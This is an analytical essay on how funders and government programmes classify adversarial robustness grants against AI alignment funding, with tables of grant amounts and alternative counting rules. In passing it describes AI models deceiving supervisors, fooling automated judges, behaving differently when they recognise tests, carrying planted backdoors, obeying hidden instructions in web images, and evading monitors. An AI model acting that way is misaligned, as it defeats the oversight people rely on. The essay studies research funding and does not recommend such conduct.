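The descriptions of three grants from 2022 and 2023 leave out the reference to AI safety. Aditi Raghunathan's grant was for research on adversarial examples, which Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Research on Adversarial Examples* (2026), a copy of the grant record, defines as inputs "optimized to cause machine learning models to make mistakes". Open Philanthropy's 2025 request set aside such mistakes in favour of competent violations. The other two grants are recorded in Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* and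 *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*. The Santa Cruz grant paid for two graduate students in Cihang Xie's lab, which already had a grant for adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", so a search for that phrase would find only the earlier grant to Xie.

Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras each received $330,792 in August 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* (2026), and three professors received $330,000 each. These nearly identical amounts look like a standard award of about $110,000 a year, which would make sense if the funder was choosing researchers more than particular projects.

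| Recipient | University | Amount | "AI safety" in the stated purpose? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Yes | Good Ventures |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Yes | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | No | Longterm Wiki |
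| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Yes | Longterm Wiki |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Yes | Good Ventures |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Yes | Good Ventures |
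| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | No | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie (renewal) | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | No | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan (as a postdoctoral researcher) | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |

The sixteen grants total $6,606,648. The three Tübingen researchers together received $1,465,000, slightly more than Mądry. Open Philanthropy also funded robustness research through grants with broader purposes, so the total is a minimum.

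### The funder's reasons

Open Philanthropy explained more of its reasoning for an earlier, smaller gift of $100,000 to Stanford for machine learning security research by Dan Boneh and a doctoral student, Florian Tramèr. Security research tests how a model performs in the worst case, which Open Philanthropy considered a promising way to ensure that models are "doing the right thing" in general. It also thought highly of Tramèr and hoped that more security funding would move the field slightly in a useful direction.

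The first reason is a short version of Christiano's worst-case argument. The other two concern people and the field, and would justify the gift even if no defence ever worked on a misaligned model. Open Philanthropy didn't say how much weight it gave each reason, so the gift is only modest evidence that it regarded security research as alignment.

Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship, which supported doctoral students, provides stronger evidence. On the fellowship's web page, Open Philanthropy told applicants that its suggested topics were "centered around 'AI alignment'", and sorted many of them into reward learning, reliability and interpretability. Reliability included getting AI systems to perform as intended on adversarially generated inputs. The page mentions Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so this version dates from that year or later and is no older than the main group of grants.

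Open Philanthropy's main argument for including reliability was that a model can fail badly on inputs unlike those in its training. It added that the harm grows as AI systems become more influential, and could be especially serious if the failure causes a system to learn the wrong objective.

That last possibility connects robustness with alignment much as FAR.AI's argument about helper models does. If an adversarial input can corrupt the goals a system learns, then resisting such inputs is part of giving it the right goals. But most of the argument applies equally to a system that has the right goals and fails under attack.

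Open Philanthropy said the topics were only examples, suggested with help from its technical advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford. The page therefore shows that Open Philanthropy thought robustness research could contribute to alignment, but not that anyone checked whether Mądry's or Song's project could do so.

### The 2021 call for alignment proposals

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy also asked for proposals specifically on alignment. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered to fund four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Adversarial robustness was not one of them. abergal (2021) collected the request and its directions on LessWrong in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*.

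The funder worried that people might be unable to judge complex behaviour well enough to reward the right things, or that a system might deceive the people judging it. It also worried about competent misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong objective. This is close to the competent violations described in the 2025 request.

A project measuring when unusual inputs cause competent misgeneralisation might have qualified. A team with a new defence against pixel changes would have had more trouble qualifying. Open Philanthropy let applicants request up to $1 million over two years, but they had to explain how success would prevent one of these failures or otherwise make AI systems less likely to take power from people. It said it would examine these explanations critically.

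The request led to $16,604,737 in grants in April 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients: eight for truthful and honest AI, seven for human feedback, six for interpretability, two for measuring risks, and one under "other". None of the fourteen researchers with robustness grants is among them.

The absence of robustness from the list of four directions could mean that Open Philanthropy no longer saw it as alignment. It could also mean that, having funded several robustness researchers that August, Open Philanthropy wanted to spend the new money on something else. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since a list of directions isn't a definition. Even so, an analyst now has one group of grants that the funder explicitly called alignment and another that it called AI safety.

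### What the choice does to a total

An analyst who wants to add the two groups together has to decide how much of each robustness grant to include. If $G_i$ is the size of grant $i$ and $s_i$ is the share of it that counts as alignment, the robustness grants contribute

$$A=\sum_i s_iG_i.$$

The rules differ only in how they set $s_i$, the share of grant $i$ that counts as alignment funding. A rule based on the funder's label sets the share to 1 for every grant the funder listed under alignment. A rule based on the threat sets it to 1 if the project studied misaligned models and 0 if it studied outside attackers. A fractional rule allows any value between 0 and 1.

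| Rule | Assumption | Early robustness grants | Total including the 2022 alignment grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's focus area | Everything under risks from advanced AI counts | $6,606,648 | $23,211,385 |
| Funder's wording | Only grants with "AI safety" in the stated purpose count | $5,949,413 | $22,554,150 |
| Fractional share | A quarter of every robustness grant counts | $1,651,662 | $18,256,399 |
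| Threat | A grant counts only if its description mentions a model with the wrong goals, or a helper model | $0 | $16,604,737 |

The focus-area rule makes the combined total about 40% higher than the threat rule does, with no disagreement about who received what.

Counting by focus area is easy to do and reproduce, but the category is too broad to measure alignment spending well. Counting by wording is worse in one respect, because it excludes Xie's renewal for lacking a phrase that may have been dropped for no particular reason.

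The threat rule is based on a better question, but grant descriptions of one or two sentences are too short to answer it. The alignment total is zero only if a missing answer counts as a "no" and unfamiliar situations are treated as a separate problem from alignment. If unfamiliar situations count too, Brendel's and Jia's grants could add as much as $910,000, although neither description gives a split between ordinary and adversarial failures. The papers that came out of each grant might justify putting some of the money back in the alignment total.

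Nothing in the records supports a quarter over a tenth or a half, and each extra ten percentage points adds about $660,000 to the total. Two analysts could also use a quarter, and report the same total, for different reasons. One might think a quarter of the research was about misaligned models, while the other might think all of it had a one-in-four chance of helping with them. Reading the papers could change the first analyst's mind, but the second would need an experiment on whether the defences carry over.

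Some grants have to be split between categories under any classification rule. Open Philanthropy gave Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley $1,111,000 for robustness, value learning, aggregating preferences and other areas. An equal four-way split would count $277,750 as robustness funding, though Steinhardt was free to spend the money differently.

Including borderline grants also changes the total. Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, partly to build a taxonomy of known attacks. It also reimbursed four researchers $2,351 for the computing costs of a study on attacks a defender hadn't foreseen, and gave $6,771 to a workshop on machine learning and computer security. Adding these three payments, the Boneh and Tramèr gift, and a quarter of Steinhardt's grant raises the early robustness total from $6.6 million to $7.1 million. Including all of Steinhardt's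 grant raises it to nearly $8 million. Choosing a different rule for what counts changes the total much more.

### Money for language models

Later grants moved towards language models, which are closer to the systems that alignment researchers worry about. Open Philanthropy recommended $45,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, for Stephen Casper's project on latent adversarial training. The grant was very small for this funder, but it supported the kind of robustness research that the 2025 request later recommended by name. Open Philanthropy's *Purdue University Language Model Research* describes a $170,000 grant for protecting language models against adversarial attacks. Both grants belong to the focus area on risks from advanced AI and have equally brief descriptions, so only their research methods give an analyst a reason to treat them differently.

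Grant titles also became less informative. The grant that Longterm Wiki lists as *ETH Zurich Foundation (USA) — Machine Learning Research Support* was about $25,000 for Tramèr and Javier Rando to run a competition on detecting trojans, which are planted backdoors.

Open Philanthropy's $12 million grant to FAR.AI was nearly twice the size of the sixteen early grants combined, but it is harder to trace because FAR.AI chose the final recipients. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* dates the grant to June 2024 and gives its purpose as advancing technical AI safety. A search of Open Philanthropy's records for robustness would miss it.

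FAR.AI's page *Grantmaking* lists four projects but not what each received. As *Grantmaking* describes them, three involve attacks or defences:

- Wenbo Guo is building automated systems to test language models' alignment against threats during training and use, including agents that write adversarial prompts.
- Ashwinee Panda is trying to protect alignment from jailbreaks, from attackers who write the start of a model's answer, and from retraining. The project's title is "Securing Alignment".
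- Tramèr is studying data poisoning, model stealing, prompt injection and consistency checks under the title "Failure Modes in Superhuman Systems".

Panda's title treats alignment as something a developer has already put into a model and must now protect from outsiders. That is a reasonable use of the word, and by that definition almost any jailbreak defence would count as alignment research. Tramèr's title suggests concern about very capable AI, but stealing a model is an ordinary security problem. A keyword search would probably put Panda's project under alignment and Guo's under testing, though both concern much the same weakness.

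The fourth project, by Nicholas Tomlin, tries to explain the decisions of superhuman systems in games such as chess and Go. If FAR.AI had split the whole $12 million equally among the four projects, $9 million would have gone to adversarial work, more than all the early grants combined. There is no reason to think FAR.AI split the money this way, so the example mainly shows how much robustness funding one broadly labelled grant could contain.

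In 2025, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* still used a broad label, "technical AI safety", for the whole request. After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it continued to support both model training and more traditional attack research, as two grants to Oxford University show.

One grant gives Lin Li and Yarin Gal $371,000 to work with Casper on latent adversarial training from March 2026 to July 2027. The method's search through a model's activations can find states that no real input would produce. Training against these states wastes effort and can make the model refuse harmless requests. Current methods avoid this by staying close to known harmful prompts, so they miss unfamiliar attacks. Li and Gal want to search more widely while keeping to "reachable" activations, meaning ones that some real input could cause.

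The project takes a different approach to a problem that Open Philanthropy's guide had proposed to solve by expanding the search region. Its method gives it one of the best claims among robustness projects to count as alignment. Yet the University of Oxford's news item *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* presents the problem as misuse, giving the example of bad actors asking a model for help making high-grade explosives. That example may not reflect why Coefficient Giving paid for the project, since a university news item has to interest general readers and explosives are easier to explain than hidden goals. Someone classifying grants by stated threat would still file it under misuse.

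The other Oxford project, by Adel Bibi and Philip Torr, also concerns adversarial images. It studies whether an ordinary-looking picture on a website could carry hidden instructions to an AI agent that views the page. An attack designed on one model often fails on another, which protects companies' closed models because attackers can't examine them directly. The team wants to know whether this is a limit of current attacks or something more fundamental. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems* describes the work as security, and much of the money pays for access to leading models. The stated threat and the method both concern security, so there is little reason to count the grant as alignment.

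### Labels at other private funders

OpenAI used the most explicit alignment label of any private funder discussed here when it announced $10 million of Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an online survey of funders updated in January 2025, lists interpretability, scalable oversight, and weak-to-strong generalisation (how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor) among the programme's directions. OpenAI's announcement also included adversarial robustness in a longer list of other topics it would consider. A robustness grant from this programme would therefore carry an alignment label, although robustness wasn't one of the programme's main aims.

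Other funders used broader labels. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund in October 2023, mainly for new methods of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and evaluation. The same methods can reveal a jailbreak or a model that deceives its developers, so readers can't tell from the fund's name and stated purpose how much of it went to alignment. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, likewise named its programme AI Safety Science.

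The FTX Future Fund, which closed in 2022, gave $30,000 for adversarial robustness prizes at ECCV, a computer vision conference. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists the prizes as an example of AI safety spending, alongside a $1.5 million grant for alignment theory. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, supports work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks. Because AI safety is such a broad category, the fund can count small robustness and alignment projects under it without having to compare them.

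### How published overviews handle it

Classifying robustness grants differently would barely change the total for AI safety funding. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, and the sixteen early grants are about 2% of that. The overview adds up spending by funder and gives no separate total for alignment, so its totals don't depend on what each robustness grant was for.

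The same problem arises in the overview's treatment of universities. It describes academic research on robustness, transparency and safe reinforcement learning as "AI safety-adjacent", and discounts it as only loosely connected to the risks of very advanced AI. Estimates of academia's contribution range from $220,000 a year, counting only researchers associated with the effective altruism movement, to $64 million when all others are included. The overview uses a figure of about $1 million, before adding a government programme.

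This treats similar research differently depending on who paid for it. Suppose two students in the same lab work on the same defence, one with $110,000 a year from Open Philanthropy and the other with the same amount from an ordinary science budget. All of the first student's money counts as AI safety spending, while the discount removes most of the second's. That can be sensible for adding up what safety funders gave. But as a measure of how much safety research exists, it treats robustness work as more relevant simply because a safety funder paid for it.

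Overviews of research can also adopt a funder's categories. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looks for papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, and includes defences against deliberate attacks under robustness. CSET took this division partly from Open Philanthropy's fellowship page and partly from a 2018 post by DeepMind's safety researchers. Open Philanthropy had presented nearly the same three groups as alignment topics, but CSET called them areas of AI safety. Because CSET drew on Open Philanthropy's categories, the two are not fully independent support for including robustness.

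Shallow Review, an online catalogue of AI safety research agendas and their funders, uses narrower categories. It puts defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection under "safeguards", which has more than 100 full-time researchers and funding from most of the big AI companies. Protection against poisoned training data is a separate entry with 5 to 20 researchers, and so is work on safeguards that still function after outsiders retrain a public model. Research on reward learning and on agents that pursue the wrong goals is under "RL safety", which has 20 to 70 researchers and lists Coefficient Giving among its funders.

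The catalogue also records whether each agenda concerns average-case or worst-case behaviour. It lists safeguards as average-case and AI control as worst-case, which fits the complaint that companies mostly fix the failures their customers are likely to meet. An analyst estimating alignment spending could include RL safety and leave out safeguards without deciding whether "robustness" belongs to alignment. But the catalogue doesn't divide each funder's spending between the entries, so the analyst would still have to get the amounts from individual grants.

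## How public programmes have classified robustness research

The US government's newest AI research programme, AI Forge, covers both robustness (outside attacks) and alignment (models with the wrong goals) but puts them under different headings, much as Shallow Review does. Older US programmes funded robustness research as security or safety, without calling it alignment. A British-led fund has alignment in its name but no heading for adversarial robustness.

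### From the Action Plan to AI Forge

America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, recommended a programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, would lead the work with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic science at US universities, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The quoted sentence doesn't mention alignment or make clear whether robustness was included because of foreign hackers, unreliable products or models with goals of their own.

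The agencies announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes 15 research challenges, which grew out of discussions with AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. Universities compete for funding to work on these challenges. NSF defines the three subjects in almost the same words as DARPA, so a science agency and a military one now use the same categories.

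A longer report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, contains the full list of challenges and is the main guide for applicants. It defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep its integrity and intended performance "under deliberate attack from a thinking adversary", which is close to the usual definition.

In AI Forge, DARPA uses "AI control" for techniques that make AI systems "reliably execute human intent", which most researchers would call alignment. Redwood Research uses the term for getting useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. DARPA's heading includes both ideas. Alignment funding in AI Forge is therefore most likely to fall under control, although none of the three headings contains the word "alignment".

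### Where the report draws the line

The control and robustness headings have five challenges each. The table gives the main failure that each one addresses:

| Heading | Challenge | What goes wrong | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Steerable models | The model pursues something other than what people intended | A badly chosen training objective, or an unfamiliar situation |
| Control | Records of where components came from | A faulty update or AI-written data changes the system's behaviour | Usually an accident |
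| Control | Secure sandboxes | An agent does things its operator didn't authorise | The agent's own goals, or unpredictable behaviour |
| Control | Intervention while the system is running | An agent departs from its operator's intent during a task | Not specified |
| Control | Tests that predict real performance | An agent does well in tests and badly afterwards | Unrealistic tests, or an agent that recognises them |
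| Robustness | Compromised training data | The model has a hidden backdoor | An outside attacker |
| Robustness | Interactive defence | Repeated probing uncovers a weakness | A human attacker, or an attacker's AI |
| Robustness | Groups of agents | Some agents mislead the others | An attacker who has taken over part of the group |
| Robustness | Systems that keep learning | New data gradually corrupts the model | An outside attacker |
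| Robustness | Credible benchmarks | Officials can't tell how well a system resists attack | Poor measurement |

DARPA calls the problems in the first control challenge "failures of intent". They include goal misspecification, in which the training objective doesn't capture what people want, and goal misgeneralisation, in which something the model learned works in training but fails badly in a new situation. DARPA wants researchers to change the model itself because it considers external guardrails brittle. It also wants models that detect their own uncertainty and prompt a person for instructions. In its 2025 request, Open Philanthropy also preferred safer models to added filters, but under the heading of adversarial machine learning.

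Suppose the army trains an AI agent to schedule spare-parts deliveries so that as few as possible are late, and the agent learns to cancel any order that looks likely to be late. The army specified the goal badly, so research on preventing this belongs under control. If an enemy altered the shipping records to make orders that are on schedule look late, the agent might cancel just as many orders, but research on preventing that belongs under robustness.

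DARPA divides even the problem of corrupted training data between control and robustness. Under control, it raises the concern that one AI system might generate flawed data that spoils the training of another. Under robustness, the concern is that someone might plant harmful files, and DARPA notes that a small, fixed number of files could be enough to create a backdoor however large the dataset is. Among other remedies, it suggests limiting how much any suspect part of the data can influence the model. That could help with both problems, since it would work whether or not the data was corrupted deliberately. A team that developed such a method could reasonably apply under either heading.

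### What counts as an AI-driven adversary

DARPA says its robustness research should protect systems against "both human and AI-driven adversaries". The AI-driven adversaries could include a model that works against its own developers, in which case robustness research would fall partly under alignment.

The details mostly suggest something narrower. In the challenge on interactive defence, the adversary is another, outside AI system, perhaps sending thousands of probes a second, and the defender's model has no bad goals of its own. DARPA wants defences that detect the probing, respond in proportion to the risk, and force the attacker to use more resources.

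The challenge on groups of agents comes closer to alignment. Its goal is to find ways for agents to work together even when an attacker has taken over some of them. A good method might work regardless of why an agent is untrustworthy. If nine agents can finish a job safely while a tenth lies to them, it may not matter whether an attacker took over the tenth or it developed its own goals.

The number of liars does matter, however. A classic result in distributed computing says that, without digital signatures, $n$ machines can be sure of reaching agreement despite $f$ unreliable ones only if

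$$n\ge 3f+1.$$

A system of ten machines can therefore tolerate three that send false information. An attacker may struggle to compromise more than three, especially if the machines run different software. But if all ten agents are copies of one misaligned model, all ten might send false information. A method that assumes most of the group is honest would then fail in the case that alignment researchers need it to handle.

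### Alignment work under other headings

DARPA classifies some research that looks like adversarial robustness as control. Its challenge on predictive tests includes attacking a system to look for deception and "goal drift", and estimating the risk of rare catastrophes instead of average performance. This work is close to worst-case alignment, and researchers could use adversarial search to do it. DARPA also wants tests that stay useful when an agent can tell it is being tested, an ability that also makes hidden misbehaviour hard to remove by adversarial training.

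The programme's manager draws the line a little differently in slides for a talk, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026). Marge classifies safety filters that fail under stress as a control problem, though a jailbreak researcher would probably call them a robustness problem. Marge also puts "interventional testbeds" under robustness, while the June report discusses interventional testing under control. Slides have to simplify, so these differences aren't strong evidence of disagreement within the agency, but they do suggest that an analyst shouldn't rely too heavily on the headings.

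Helper models come up mainly under the third heading, interpretability. One challenge there is to check the work of AI systems that know more science than any human expert. DARPA suggests better scalable oversight and automated judges, and ways to test the judges' reliability. A system that learned to fool such a judge would be doing what FAR.AI warned about in 2023. A project to make the judge harder to fool would probably fit best under this challenge, so counting only the control heading as alignment would leave out one of the clearest cases of robustness research that helps alignment.

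### The argument for public money

DARPA funds work on these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff" and so are not the main concern of private companies. Military systems may have to act faster than people can supervise, keep secret information separate, and meet strict certification rules, and DARPA believes the lack of immediate payoff leaves research on these needs underfunded. Marge makes the same point on a slide: "The market will not solve this organically".

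This is an argument about additionality, and it is stronger for some challenges than others. Few companies can earn much from a benchmark good enough to help an official decide whether a weapon system is safe to use, but companies that sell AI agents already have good reasons to defend them against attackers who adapt. DARPA gives no figures for what companies spend on any of the 15 challenges, so its claim that companies neglect them is an informed judgement.

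Eight leading AI companies attended the January 2026 workshop that helped choose the challenges. Their involvement makes the judgement more credible, because they presumably know which problems they aren't working on, but they also benefit if the government pays for research they can use. One of DARPA's stated aims is to make the problems less risky for companies to invest in later. If that works, some of the grants will have brought forward research that companies would eventually have paid for.

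DARPA presents all this work as national security research, but some people who told alignment researchers about the call for university teams described AI Forge as a crucial step towards getting alignment research used by the government and the military. That description fits much of the work under the control heading. However, it would be a poor reason to count a grant for resisting poisoned data as alignment, because it describes what supporters hope the programme as a whole will achieve.

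### No awards to count yet

In its request for information to universities, DARPA described projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The first round capped each project's total budget, including labour and overheads, at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. One project at that limit would receive slightly more in a year than Mądry's lab received from Open Philanthropy over three years.

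The award amounts will also understate the cost of the research, because applicants estimate their computing needs separately and leave cloud costs out of their main budgets. Marge lists computing and access to frontier models among AI companies' contributions. Two projects with the same grant could therefore use very different amounts of resources.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities. GovSignals' *AI Forge* noted that the first round had closed by late August 2026, when the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. DARPA's own page still listed no awards in late October. For now, the headings show what the agencies want to fund but not how they will divide the money.

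The DARPA awards should be easier to classify than most philanthropic grants. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, which must address one challenge under one heading. If DARPA publishes the challenge alongside each award, an analyst won't have to guess the category from a two-sentence description.

Applicants can still choose their heading strategically. A lab that wanted to use latent adversarial training to remove planted backdoors could apply under compromised training data, or rewrite the proposal to be about steerable models if it expected less competition there. The grant would look like security or alignment funding depending on the heading, even though the experiments would be nearly the same.

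By November, GovSignals was showing a second set of nine challenges under four headings, including a new one, AI assurance. Control has three challenges, including one on AI systems that do research and development autonomously. Robustness has only two: protecting a mission against adversaries who adapt, and keeping AI secure and available after a compromise.

Robustness has fallen from a third of the challenges to about 22%. That may reflect a change in priorities, but some of it could be relabelling. For example, checking the scientific work of AI systems that surpass human experts has moved from interpretability to assurance. Robustness benchmarks no longer have their own challenge, and a team that builds them might now apply under assurance. Robustness spending, if tracked by heading, could therefore fall while the same researchers carried on with the same work.

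### What earlier programmes called it

The other programmes use several different labels. The last column is about each programme's stated aims, since individual projects may go further:

| Programme | What it funds | Main label | Is alignment among the stated aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD (DARPA, from 2019) | Theory, defences and tests for machine learning under attack | Defence against deception | No |
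| SABER (DARPA) | Ways to attack and assess AI used on the battlefield | Security | No |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF, from 2023) | Learning systems with strong evidence of safety | Safety | Not by name |
| The Alignment Project (UK-led, from 2025) | Research on alignment and control | Alignment | Yes |

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, defines a deception attack as one that makes a machine learning system behave incorrectly by manipulating its inputs. In alignment research, deception usually means that a model misleads the people who supervise it. An analyst who searched grant records for "deception" could therefore misclassify GARD as research on models that deceive their supervisors.

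DARPA asked for theory that would explain why systems are vulnerable, defences against whole classes of attack rather than just tiny pixel changes, and realistic tests. It wanted the research to cover audio and video as well as images, and to include physical attacks such as stickers on street signs. It considered adversarial training promising but slow and too narrow.

DARPA's GARD programme also barred the organisations it selected to build defences from running the tests. A blind test on misaligned models would need the same separation, among other things. But GARD relied on published attacks and did not allow its researchers to develop new ones to advance their work. Attacks that appeared during the programme's four years counted, so the tests could get harder over time. Even so, a defence might have looked strong only because nobody had yet published an attack designed to beat it.

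When it announced the programme, DARPA (2019) called attacks on machine learning an "acute safety challenge" and gave the example of a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit. Intel, which led one of the teams with Georgia Tech, described its part as a multimillion-dollar effort to improve cybersecurity. Both the safety and cybersecurity labels are reasonable for the stop sign example, because an attack causes the error and a crash could result, but neither implies that the car has the wrong goals.

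GARD was large by the standards of this field. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 alone (DefenseScoop, 2024), about 50% more than Open Philanthropy's sixteen early robustness grants combined. It requested nothing for 2025 because the programme was ending. DARPA (2021) had already publicly released GARD's testbed, datasets and tools so that other researchers could evaluate their defences. DARPA also gave the tools to the Pentagon's AI office to adapt for military use.

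An analyst can fairly confidently leave GARD out of a total for alignment funding. Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions are short, but DARPA described at length the threat GARD was meant to counter, which was an outsider who tampers with data or inputs. Some of GARD's tools might still help alignment researchers, but that was not the programme's purpose.

DARPA's later programme SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) focuses even more clearly on attackers. Its manager wants to know how an enemy could combine different attacks "to cause real harm on the battlefield". DARPA is funding a team and methods to attack military AI systems before an enemy does, because it thinks nobody has a well-developed way to assess the systems already in use.

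Universities sometimes describe DARPA-funded work in their own terms. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award to Make AI* describes a project whose work on adversarial robustness covers jailbreaks and hidden instructions. The researchers plan to use reinforcement learning to help language models "stay aligned with their intended goals". Here alignment is something the model already has and an attacker might disrupt, as in Panda's project for FAR.AI. A search for "aligned" would find this project but miss the control challenges in AI Forge that concern unintended goals.

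### Safety without an attacker

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is harder to classify. NSF set it up in 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and announced $10.9 million in awards that November. In its summary of the call, NSF asked for systems that are robust to extreme events, and for ways to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. It acknowledged that proving a system safe for every possible input may be impossible, and suggested testing systems in realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions instead.

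Adversarial robustness fits the NSF programme because an adversary is one way to produce pessimistic conditions. So does work on a robot that has to cope with a flood, which involves no adversary. NSF also said that researchers might need to look inside a model to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss, which could help reveal hidden goals. The word "safe" covers all three, and the summary did not use the word "alignment" for any of them.

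The shared funding could also lead to double counting, because Open Philanthropy's contribution could appear in totals for both philanthropy and government programmes. An analyst who combines the two totals should subtract the contribution from one of them before deciding how much of the programme counts as alignment.

The national plan for AI research, which the White House updated in 2023, also combines the subjects. It sets priorities for federal agencies but doesn't award grants. One of its strategies is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The first edition had the same strategy in 2016, almost ten years before AI Forge. Within that strategy, it listed securing AI against attacks separately from achieving long-term safety and "value-alignment".

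### A fund with alignment in its name

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and supported about 60 projects. Its partners include the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, so more than one government now uses the "alignment" label.

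The fund's research agenda covers both making models that don't attempt dangerous actions and stopping those actions if they do. Its subjects include complexity theory, game theory, reinforcement learning, interpretability, and monitoring and red-teaming. Adversarial robustness is not a main heading. The closest is probably monitoring and red-teaming, where researchers can test whether a model that attempts harm could evade the systems monitoring it. This is much like attacking a jailbreak filter, except that the model is the adversary.

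This fund does not include the institute's own tests of jailbreak safeguards, which Davies described. The institute therefore works on both problems but uses the alignment label mainly for one of them. This is some evidence that a funder can take robustness seriously and still find a narrower alignment category useful.

A fund's name doesn't show what each project contributes. If the Alignment Project funded a team to test whether a monitor is easy to fool, all of the money would be labelled alignment funding, but the same experiments would be labelled security research under a DARPA grant. With either funder, the results would be equally useful to a company that wanted to monitor its own models.

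### Two ways to reach the same total

The headings show what an agency wants to be seen funding, and sometimes which failures it has in mind. They don't show how much money goes towards addressing each failure, because agencies seldom split a budget by threat. AI Forge is an example of how much that missing breakdown could matter, even when the headings are unusually detailed.

Suppose DARPA had funded one project for each of the 15 original challenges, at the $1.5 million limit. The whole programme would cost $22.5 million, and an analyst could count the alignment part in several ways:

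| Rule | Challenges that count | Alignment total |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole programme | 15 | $22.5 million |
| Count everything under control | 5 | $7.5 million |
| Count the control challenges that most clearly concern wrong goals or deception | 3 | $4.5 million |
| Count those three, plus the robustness challenges on backdoors and groups of agents | 5 | $7.5 million |

The second and fourth rules give the same total, but only $4.5 million of it comes from projects that both rules include. The second includes research on tracking software components, which may have little to do with a model's goals, while the fourth includes research on detecting backdoors, on the theory that it might also help detect hidden misalignment. Two analysts using these rules could publish the same total without noticing that they had classified four projects differently.

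DARPA already expects teams working on compromised training data to specify the threats they address. If it asked every team to do the same and published the answers with the award amounts, analysts could see which projects they disagreed about.
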